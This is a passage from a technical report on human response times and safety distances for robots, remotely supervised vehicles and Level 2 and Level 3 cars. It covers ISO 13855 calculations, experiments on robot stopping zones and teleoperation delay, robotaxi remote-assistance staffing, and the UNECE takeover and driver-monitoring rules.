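The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers mobile machines. When the person's direction of approach is unknown, it adds a term for how far the hazard moves, which Pilz gives as:

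> SM = v₀ × T − (d ÷ 2) × tₘ² + (a ÷ 2) × t²

Here v₀ is the starting speed, d is the deceleration, tₘ is the braking time, a is any acceleration before braking and t is the response time of the controls. For the robot in the table, which does not accelerate, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 − 1,250 × 0.4² = 300 mm. This equals its movement before braking plus its braking distance.

### Speed, payload and reach

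Robot manufacturers publish stopping times and distances for these calculations. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* plots both against arm speed, for the rated load and for about 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum payload. The graphs apply to particular acceleration settings, so an engineer who changes the settings can't rely on them.

The next table shows why speed and payload matter. It keeps the response time and allowances from the 1,250 mm example and changes one condition at a time.

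| Condition | Braking time | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 1,250 mm |
| Half the speed | 0.2 s | 730 mm |
| Twice the speed | 0.8 s | 2,590 mm |
| Heavier load that halves the deceleration | 0.8 s | 2,090 mm |

A robot that slows to half speed as someone approaches can keep working until the person is a little over half the original distance away. The heavier load adds only 200 mm to the robot's braking distance, but the robot also takes 0.4 seconds longer to stop, and the person can walk another 640 mm in that time.

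Reach affects how far a tool travels while the arm stops, because the main joints of many arms rotate. Epson gives the stopping distance of two joints in degrees. If a joint turns 20 degrees while stopping, a tool 400 mm from it travels 140 mm, and a tool 800 mm away travels 279 mm. An extended arm is also harder to brake. Doubling a load's distance from the joint makes it four times as hard to slow the rotation, so the joint will probably turn further before it stops.

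Faults can matter more than any of these. To allow for a single failure, Epson tells users to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and to assume that each joint travels to its mechanical stop. The extra half second adds 800 mm for human movement alone, which would increase the distance in the light curtain example from 630 to 1,430 mm.

### The cost of stopping too often

The simplest way to run speed and separation monitoring is to assume the longest stopping time and the highest robot speed at every moment. This is safe but can nearly stop production.

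Scalera and colleagues compared three ways of setting the zone around a robot, using a light seven-jointed arm and 27 volunteers. The arm moved between four points for 30 seconds, not counting interruptions, while each volunteer walked back and forth past it at a steady pace. The first method used a fixed zone based on the worst case. The second repeatedly chose the shortest workable stopping time from a list. The third calculated the shortest stop the joints could manage from their current position and speed, and counted only the robot's movement towards the person during braking.

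| Average result | Fixed zone | Stopping time from a list | Calculated stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.40 s | 0.20 s | 0.17 s |
| Radius of the zone | 1.75 m | about 0.6 m | about 0.47 m |
| Time to finish the task | 90.4 s | 42.5 s | 35.5 s |
| Share of that time at a standstill | 65.0% | 21.8% | 15.8% |
| Number of stops | 20.1 | 16.3 | 7.3 |

With the fixed zone, the robot took three times as long as it would have alone. It stood still for about 59 seconds, or roughly 3 seconds per stop, compared with less than a second per stop for the calculated zone. Most of the lost time therefore came from longer stops, because the participant had to walk much further before the robot could restart.

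The fixed zone was about 1.3 metres larger than the calculated one, but the extra 0.23 seconds of stopping time accounts for only 0.37 metres of that, the distance a person walks in that time. The rest comes from treating the robot as if it always moved at top speed, even while braking. Engineers can remove much of this excess without making more favourable assumptions about the person.

When participants walked all the way round the robot's table, the task time rose to 45.8 seconds even with the calculated zone, compared with 55.4 seconds with the list. However, participants had been told to keep walking and ignore the robot. Workers who know they are holding up production may keep out of the robot's way or try to switch the sensors off.

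The experiment compared productivity, not injuries. A smaller zone is as safe as a larger one only if the calculated stopping time is right, and a 0.2-metre error matters much more in a 0.47-metre zone than in a 1.75-metre one. Scalera and colleagues assumed the robot's mass and friction were known, and suggest a more cautious calculation when they are not. They also expect the choice of method to matter more for heavier robots.

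### When the sensor is late or wrong

A separation distance protects a person only if the sensor detects them. Scalera and colleagues used a depth camera that tracked the head, chest and arms, and the system checked the distance 20 times a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 80 mm between two checks. If a colleague or a shelf blocks the camera's view of that person for half a second, the person can move 800 mm undetected.

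A sensor can also detect a person who is not there, for example because of a reflection, and stop the robot unnecessarily. Confirming each detection before stopping the robot could reduce these false alarms, but every 0.1 seconds of checking adds 160 mm to the distance for human movement. Uber's one-second delay before braking, described earlier, was meant to solve the same problem, and a delay that long would add 1.6 metres in a robot cell.

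Sensors that monitor a volume instead of a flat curtain can be harder to get past undetected. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that nobody can reach around, over or under a three-dimensional zone that fits the hazard well. DGUV's guidance on the current standard still uses the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s for such zones, so a safety distance is still needed.

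### People who run, fall or flinch

ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards a machine, or anyone under 14. ISO describes the standard's approach speeds as proven in practice, but notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. In the earlier example, someone who runs through the light curtain at 4 m/s covers the 630 mm in 0.16 seconds, when the robot is only about halfway through its stopping time. A site where people may run, such as one with an escape route beside the robot, needs a fence or a larger distance between the light curtain and the robot.

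A person already close to the robot may also move suddenly because the robot startles them. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied this with 29 people who sat answering a quiz on a tablet. A robot arm moved nearby, then approached and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet's edge. It approached at 25 cm/s in one set of trials and at 55 to 100 cm/s in another. Two people then checked videos of the trials for signs of startle or surprise, such as blinking, raised eyebrows, freezing or jerking away.

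People reacted significantly more often the first time the robot approached. Kirschner and colleagues excluded this first approach from their estimates of how often people react at each speed and distance. The estimates therefore describe people who already know what the robot may do, and probably understate how often a new worker or visitor would be startled.

They used the estimates to make the robot slow down as it came closer, aiming to keep reactions to 15% of approaches or fewer. Eleven people tested the result. Where the two observers disagreed, the table gives both figures.

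| Distance from the tablet | Robot speed | Approaches with a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 40.5 cm/s | 0% or 5% |
| 20 cm | 33 cm/s | 0% or 5% |
| 15 cm | 25.5 cm/s | 0% or 5% |
| 10 cm | 18 cm/s | 13% |
| 5 cm | 10.5 cm/s | 14% or 19% |
| 0 cm | 3 cm/s | 25% or 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues count five of the six distances as successes, but at 5 cm one observer's figure was above the target. At the closest distance, about 4 cm from people's fingertips, the robot was barely moving and people still reacted at least a quarter of the time. Slowing it further would probably not solve this, so the robot may have to stay further away. With only 11 participants, one or two reactions can change a percentage considerably.

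Engineers can't convert these percentages into distances. The percentages include blinks and raised eyebrows, which don't move a person closer to the robot, and they don't show how far or how fast people moved.

The results matter most for robots that use power and force limiting, because speed and separation monitoring would rarely let a moving robot come so close to a person. Even if the robot stopped 0.15 seconds after detecting someone, the person's movement alone would require 240 mm of separation. Where contact is allowed, a person who flinches may hit the arm harder than the designer expected, or hit something else. Making the robot's movements less startling usefully supplements force limits, but with a target of 15%, people could still react in about one approach in seven.

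### When stopping is dangerous

An automatic stop protects people only if the machine is safe when it is not moving. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, stopping it may leave them trapped. ISO 10218-2 therefore has separate requirements for preventing people from becoming trapped and for moving the robot without drive power. An arm holding up a heavy part may drop if the power fails, unless brakes keep it in position. The distances in ISO 13855 do not cover this, because the standard excludes hazards from falling under gravity.

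The problem is greatest for machines that need power to stay upright, like the two-legged robots mentioned earlier, or to stay in the air. A drone that stops its rotors falls on anyone below.

ISO's definition of T can still help with such machines, because T ends when the intended reduction in risk is achieved, even if something is still moving. For a two-legged robot, that might be when it has knelt down. If kneeling takes 2 seconds, a person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, and few workplaces have that much free space around every robot. The robot's own movement and the sensor's delay would add to the distance needed.

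The robot could instead step away while keeping its balance. ISO 13855 recognises safety functions that keep people at a distance by changing a machine's path as well as its speed. But the robot needs working motors, sensors and software throughout the manoeuvre, and a clear space to move into. If a fault in the motors, sensors or software made the robot dangerous, it may be unable to step away or kneel. Only a barrier then protects people nearby, unless the robot is too light to hurt them when it falls.

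## Intervening from a distance and supervising several machines

The machine can injure people near it but not a remote operator, who sees those people after a delay. How much the delay matters depends on whether the operator drives the vehicle (remote driving) or only advises it (remote assistance).

A remote driver has to act before the commitment point, but a remote assistant usually does not. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a lorry's request went unanswered, the lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

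### Adding up the delays

Before a remote driver can respond to an event, a camera has to record it, an encoder has to compress the video, and the network has to carry the video to a screen. The driver's command then travels back to the vehicle, which starts to brake or turn. The table adds up the delays from these steps for a vehicle moving at 50 km/h, which travels about 1.4 metres every 100 ms. The delays are illustrative, but the human response time is the 1.5 seconds that Green's review, described earlier, gives for surprises.

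| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and encoding | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Network, vehicle to operator | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Decoding and display | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Human response | 1,500 ms | 20.8 m |
| Network, operator to vehicle | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Actuation (brakes or steering) | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| **Total** | **1,900 ms** | **26.4 m** |

The driver and the brakes take time to respond even when the driver is in the seat, so working remotely adds only 250 ms of delay, or 3.5 metres of travel. That extra distance can still cause a collision. If a driver in the seat, braking at 7 m/s², would stop just short of a pedestrian, a remote driver braking equally hard but 3.5 metres later would hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h.

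Real connections can be slower. In tests over a 4G network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured a delay of about 300 ms from the vehicle to the operator and 100 ms back. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in those 400 ms.

### Driving with delayed video

Delay affects steering differently from braking, because a driver steers by making small corrections and watching their effect. With delayed video, the operator turns the wheel, sees no change and may turn it further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the vehicle has turned too far and the operator has to steer back.

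*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises an experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) in which 28 people drove a simulated car with 0, 150 or 300 ms of delay. A delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair their driving. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse, especially when steering round pylons, but often still coped with simple or slow tasks. A delay that varied during the drive did not consistently make driving worse.

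Varying delay is still a practical problem. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) concludes from measurements on German roads that remote driving is possible in principle, but that mobile networks vary too much for it to be reliable at all times. One proposed remedy is an algorithm that suggests a lower speed when the delay grows. At 16 km/h, a vehicle travels only 1.8 metres in 400 ms.

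In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people with an average age of 23 used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. For both speed and accuracy, the first significant change between consecutive delays came between 200 and 300 ms.

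Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, because speed and brain activity did not change significantly between 400 and 500 ms. This is a poor basis for a safety limit, because performance had already fallen at a delay of 300 ms, and a measure that stops getting worse may have reached its worst possible level. With ten participants, the experiment could also have missed a further drop in speed.

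People seem to cope with delay partly by slowing down, which a simple automatic controller does not do. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated runs in which software kept a vehicle in its lane using delayed video. Control became unstable at a video delay somewhere between 150 and 225 ms, or at a shorter one if the commands were also delayed. No human took part, so this sharp limit may not apply to remote drivers.

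### Why delay limits are hard to compare

A simulator has its own delay, so adding 300 ms of network delay makes the total longer than 300 ms. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured their simulator's delay by turning the steering wheel and timing how long the image took to respond. With no added delay, it took 413 ms, which is longer than the added delay that impaired driving in Neumeier's experiment.

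Twenty-five people then drove a remote car past hazards such as a rolling box, roadworks and pedestrians leaving a bus. The four main conditions combined an added delay of 100 or 300 ms, for a total delay of roughly 500 or 700 ms, with moderate or heavy video compression. A fifth condition had no added delay and the clearest video.

Drivers reversed their steering significantly more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, but their average speed was not significantly lower. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the experiment cannot show whether the longer delay caused more crashes. The 413 ms delay that all drivers experienced may also have hidden some of the harm, because even the best condition was slow.

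With moderately compressed video, drivers with 300 ms of added delay stayed within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues call this an acceptable operating point, but similar speeds do not show that the driving was equally safe, because an operator who keeps up their speed despite a longer delay may be taking more risk.

They also recommend monitoring operators' hearts to detect overload early. Their results do not support this well, because the figures conflict. In one condition, the heart rate is about 66 beats a minute, but the time between beats is 0.65 seconds, which would mean 92 beats a minute. The results table also shows heart rate rising when the video improved, while the text describes the opposite.

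### How long it takes to understand an unfamiliar scene

The experiments above tested people who were already driving. An operator who has just connected to a vehicle must first find out where it is, what is blocking it and who is nearby. Little direct evidence exists on how long this takes. The closest evidence comes from the traffic-clip experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, described earlier, in which people's accuracy in placing the surrounding cars levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds.

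A remote operator may need less time if the vehicle is stationary and the question is simple, such as whether an object in the road is a bag. Poor video can slow the operator's response. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) in which operators reacted significantly more slowly when the video was heavily compressed. With milder compression, operators noticed the loss of quality but did not perform significantly worse.

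At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 100 to 170 metres in 7 to 12 seconds. An operator who starts looking only when the vehicle signals for help is therefore unlikely to prevent an imminent collision, however fast the network is. To be useful in an emergency, a remote driver would have to be watching already, and would have the same difficulty staying alert as a Level 2 driver.

### How many machines one person can supervise

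A company saves little by moving drivers to an office if each vehicle still needs its own driver. The saving comes when one operator looks after several vehicles, robots or drones. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed a simple estimate of how many, based on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. The number of machines one person can handle is the fan-out:

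> fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a drone can survey fields for 9 minutes before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 1 minute, the fan-out is 10. But an operator who has been attending to nine other drones may need 30 seconds to recall what this one was doing. That raises the interaction time to 1.5 minutes and cuts the fan-out to 7.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that machines need help one after another, so that the operator is always busy and no machine waits. In practice, several machines can need help at the same time, and some then have to wait.

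### When two vehicles ask for help at once

Suppose one operator supports six robotaxis. Each requests help once an hour on average, and each answer takes a minute. The operator is then busy for 6 minutes an hour, a workload of 10%. Even at this low workload, two vehicles may request help at the same moment, and the second then gets its answer after two minutes instead of one.

If requests arrive at random, the share that have to wait equals the workload. The average wait before the operator starts on one of these requests is:

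> average wait = answer time ÷ (2 × (1 − workload))

| Vehicles | Workload | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 33 s |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 1 min |
| 48 | 80% | 80% | 2.5 min |
| 54 | 90% | 90% | 5 min |

These vehicles have a neglect time of 59 minutes, so their fan-out is 60. An operator with 54 vehicles is below that limit and has 6 free minutes an hour, but nine out of ten requests have to wait, and those wait 5 minutes on average. Going from 48 vehicles to 54 increases the workload by an eighth and doubles the average wait.

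Sharing requests among a group of operators shortens waits, because any free operator can take the next request. It helps much less when many vehicles need help for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left groups of Waymo's robotaxis standing at junctions. Waymo later said the blackout caused a spike in requests to its remote assistance teams, which overwhelmed the system, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*.

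A made-up example shows how an average can hide such an event. If 200 vehicles request help from 10 operators at once and each response takes a minute, the last vehicles wait 19 minutes before an operator responds. Yet the 200 minutes of work would raise the operators' average workload for that day by only 1.4 percentage points.

A slow response to a stopped car is mainly a problem for its passengers and the traffic behind it, but a slow response to a drone on course to hit another aircraft could cause a collision. Suppose the drone alerts its pilot 20 seconds before a possible collision and has to start turning 8 seconds before. A pilot who needs 7 seconds to understand the alert and respond has 5 seconds to spare. But if the pilot first spends 6 seconds finishing an instruction to another drone, the turn starts a second too late. An experiment in which pilots watch a single drone wouldn't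 measure this delay, so researchers also need to test collision alerts while pilots are busy with other drones.

### What robotaxi companies say about their remote operators

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles how their remote operators work. The table combines their letters with later answers included in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays are one-way transmission times and exclude the time the operator needs.

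| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Can operators drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not published | not published | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | not published | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published | No |
| Tesla | not published | not published | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | not published | Only to move a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph |
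| Zoox | not published | 333 ms | No |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less. Waymo says in its letter that nobody has used its 2 mph function outside training.

The companies argue that delay matters little for remote assistance because the vehicle keeps driving itself and can reject bad advice. Zoox, for example, says its robotaxi would not act on advice that was outdated and unsafe. The argument is reasonable for network delay, since a car that checks the road with its own sensors does not depend on the operator's slightly outdated view.

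The argument is weaker when the operator makes a mistake that the car does not catch. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether a slow connection contributed, but gives no evidence that it did. A wrong answer would be just as dangerous over a fast connection. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, and this case supports his view.

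Waymo gives the most detail on staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time. Waymo's letter gives a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant on duty, although some vehicles will be parked or charging. The assistants answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. Waymo says the average answer takes "a matter of seconds", including transmission, and that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone replies.

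These figures do not show how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles in that time. If each answer took 30 seconds, the assistants could handle up to about one request every 3 miles, but they could also be idle most of the day. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, believes they withhold the figures to hide how limited the vehicles are. The companies say the figures are commercially sensitive or could mislead.

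Outside checks of remote assistance have been narrow. TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. According to Waymo, the auditors visited a site, reviewed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance. Waymo does not say that the auditors measured delays or answer times. Markey's office collected the companies' own figures but does not report testing them.

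The United States has no federal standard for delay in remote assistance, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office knows of no research that identifies how much delay is dangerous. The office has announced a bill that would set standards for delay and for operators' location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their operations. A limit on network delay alone would not cover most of the time a vehicle spends waiting. Network delay differs by a tenth of a second each way between Waymo's American and overseas centres, while a vehicle in a queue can wait for minutes. Regulators would learn more from the longest times between request and answer, especially during events like the San Francisco blackout.

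## How vehicle rules allow for human response time

Regulators allow for drivers' response time in two ways. A Level 3 car must keep driving for a time after it signals the driver to take over. A Level 2 car must monitor the driver and give a warning after a few seconds of inattention.

The Level 3 rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's vehicle forum agrees technical rules that member countries use to approve new models. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without help from the driver. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

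Few drivers have used such a system. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot received the first approval under the regulation, in Germany in December 2021, and BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it launched in January 2026.

### What the car does while it waits for the driver

The table follows a Level 3 car travelling at 108 km/h whose driver never responds to a takeover request.

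| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include a signal the driver can feel | 120 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 300 m |
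| 17.5 s | Comes to a stop | about 410 m |

The last row assumes that the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration it should normally aim for in this manoeuvre. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. If the driver doesn't, the system switches off once the car has stopped, and the driver cannot use it again without restarting the car.

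Stopping the entertainment removes one distraction, but the rule does not affect handheld devices, which slow drivers down more.

Drivers can take over by steering, by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or by using the off switch. They can also grasp the wheel in response to a takeover request, but this works only if the car confirms that they are attentive. To count as attentive, a driver must be looking mainly at the road or into the mirrors, or have their head turned towards the driving task. UNECE therefore recognises that a driver may be holding the wheel before they are ready to drive. But a camera can confirm only where a driver is looking, and the driver may need several more seconds to understand the traffic.

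The car must not switch to a Level 2 system automatically, because the driver might then believe that the car was still driving itself. It is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, which should help during the first seconds after the driver takes over, when steering is unsteady.

### Why a driver may have less than ten seconds

After asking the driver to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop for an unresponsive driver. This does not mean that the request must come at least 10 seconds before a hazard.

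For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the driver gets the full 10 seconds. UNECE requires the car to make the request early enough to complete the whole sequence in the table before the event. The request must therefore come about 410 metres before the exit at 108 km/h, and about 520 metres before it at 130 km/h.

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close the problem is. In the broken-down lorry example, the tone sounds 8 seconds before the expected impact, so a car that waited 10 seconds before braking would hit the lorry.

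The car must therefore be able to deal with the lorry without the driver's help. It has to keep operating while it waits for the driver, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system can be active. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it has to start 3 seconds before the expected impact, so the driver has 5 seconds after the tone to change lanes before the car intervenes. UNECE classes any harder braking as an emergency manoeuvre, during which the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. The car may also weaken or block a driver's input that would cause a collision, such as a swerve into an occupied lane.

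Manufacturers have to set the system's top speed according to how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect objects. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes act. If the sensors cannot reliably detect objects that far ahead, the top speed has to be lower. This limit protects people better than the 10-second rule because it works even if the driver is asleep.

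The car cannot avoid every collision, for instance when something suddenly appears just in front of it. UNECE accepts this but does not allow the system to switch off in such a situation.

Ten seconds is also too short for some drivers. Drivers who see no reason to hurry, like those in the 60-second countdown experiment, may still be putting things away when the car begins to stop.

### Checking that someone can take over

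The driver has to be in the driver's seat to take over, so the car must make a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt.

The car also has to check that the driver is awake and able to respond. The manufacturer chooses which signs to monitor, such as blinking, closed eyes, deliberate movements or use of the controls. At least two of these signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If not, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request.

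These intervals add up. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that they are available, and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed:

> 30 s until the warning + 15 s until the request + 10 s until the manoeuvre = 55 s

At 130 km/h, the car covers almost 2 kilometres before it begins to stop. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten this distance considerably, because UNECE allows the system to treat the driver as unavailable at any time. A long delay is acceptable only because the car is supposed to be driving safely throughout.

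### When the car itself fails

Any failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation must trigger a takeover request immediately. The car then normally keeps driving while it waits the usual 10 seconds for the driver to take over. UNECE does not count the loss of a single sensor as a severe failure unless something else also makes the system unsafe.

After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once and brake harder than 4 m/s². Severe failures include very rare faults in essential parts of the automation, such as an electronic control unit, and vehicle faults such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way.

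In these cases UNECE accepts that the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements, and asks only that the system "aim at" a safe handover. A driver whose car loses power at 130 km/h may therefore get no fixed amount of time to take over. A stricter rule would be hard to write, because no regulation can guarantee that broken equipment will keep driving for 10 seconds. Protection has to come from backup parts and from making such failures rare.

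### The careful driver that the car has to match

UNECE requires a Level 3 car to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations it gives exact conditions. When a slower vehicle cuts into the lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than:

> difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.18 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² uses 0.83 seconds of that, which leaves 0.35 seconds for the car to respond and its brakes to build up force. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

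For other situations, the car has to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex gives two computer models of such a driver as guidance. If the simulated driver can avoid a collision, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too. The models describe an attentive person who is already driving, so they do not predict how long someone reading a book will take to respond to a takeover request.

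One model has fixed delays. It assumes that a car in the next lane may wander up to 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. Once the car moves further, the simulated driver takes:

- 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk
- another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down
- 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s²

At 60 km/h, a driver with these times would travel 19 metres before starting to brake for an obstacle and stop after about 42 metres in total. The times add up to 1.15 seconds before braking, slightly less than the 1.25 seconds in Green's review for common signals such as brake lights, and well below the 1.5 seconds for surprises. In a cut-in, the simulated driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

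The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts whether two vehicles are heading for a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. Its simulated driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, braking gently at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is developing and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

### How the model drivers compare with real ones

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in abruptly. The recordings came from a study that filmed more than 3,000 American volunteers during their everyday driving. In every case the real driver was not distracted and avoided the crash by braking.

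The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles moved, removed the real driver's braking and let each model drive instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake (no crash) | 4 | 0 |
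| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

All three crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. Fixed delays cause trouble in such cases because a real driver would see the swerve and respond faster. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, the car's side is still about 0.5 metres from the lane line when it leaves its wandering zone. The model starts to brake 1.15 seconds later. By then, a car drifting at 0.4 m/s will just about have reached the line, but one swerving at 1.5 m/s will be more than a metre past it.

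The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five events, and once it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model does not behave like the competent, careful driver it is meant to represent, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model seems to be overly careful.

Some of the half-second delay may come from how the researchers timed the real drivers. They counted a response from the moment the car was slowing at 0.2 m/s², which a driver can achieve by lifting a foot off the accelerator, whereas the model's response starts with braking. This difference in timing does not explain the three crashes, because the real drivers avoided crashing in the same situations.

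Choosing only near-crashes also favours the human drivers, since none of them crashed. The bias is probably small, because only three of the researchers' initial 685 events were crashes. A bigger limitation is that all 38 events were cut-ins, so the results do not show how the models perform when the vehicle ahead brakes or moves aside to reveal an obstacle.

If the simulated driver used as a benchmark is too slow, a regulator may excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided. If it is too cautious, the regulator may demand that the car prevent crashes no human could, which is stricter than the rule intends but endangers no one. A regulator who has to use one of these models for cut-ins should therefore prefer the Fuzzy Safety Model. However, a car that copied this model might brake so often for harmless movements that it annoyed its owner and surprised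 the drivers behind.

Mattas and colleagues, who developed the Fuzzy Safety Model, had earlier tested both models on everyday motorway traffic filmed by drones. Their test included few, if any, of the emergencies the models are meant for. The way engineers describe each test scenario can also affect the result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares the models' performance in recorded traffic with their performance in versions of the same scenarios reduced to a few parameters. For example, a simplified cut-in might give the other car one constant sideways speed, and the result then depends heavily on which speed the engineer picks.

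Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to the models and testing them on both near-crashes and crashes. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes one alternative, an unimpaired simulated driver who always watches the conflict. This driver's delay varies, based on the Waymo research on response timing described earlier, which addresses the main fault in the fixed-delay model. But a regulator would want independent tests before adopting a benchmark designed by a company whose cars it has to judge.

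### Level 2: timing how long the driver looks away

At Level 2 the driver is responsible throughout, so the car never has to drive unsupervised. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to detect two kinds of disengagement. A driver is physically disengaged when their hands are off the wheel, and visually disengaged when they look away from everything that matters for driving, even if they are looking at the dashboard.

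The table gives the deadline for each step at speeds above 10 km/h in the regulation's original version. The times run from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, but eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request to look or hold the wheel | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
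| Instruction to drive without assistance | 13 s | none set | none set |
| Car begins an automatic stop | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

At 108 km/h, a driver can look away for 150 metres before the first request and for 540 metres before the car begins to stop. A system that can suggest and make lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway before stopping. A driver who causes more than one automatic stop cannot use the system again until they restart the car.

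These limits are long compared with the time a driver has to notice a silent failure. In the earlier example, where a car failed to brake for a lorry, the driver had about 2 seconds to notice. A driver could look away for those 2 seconds and crash without receiving any request. The limits can stop long periods of inattention, but they cannot ensure that a driver is looking when the system fails.

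The rules are also weak on repeated glances away from the road. A driver counts as looking at the road again after as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would see the road only 4% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to address repeated glances away but lets them choose how.

UNECE also acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is not thinking about driving. In the Volvo test-track experiment, 28% of the drivers crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, and a camera would have counted them as visually engaged.

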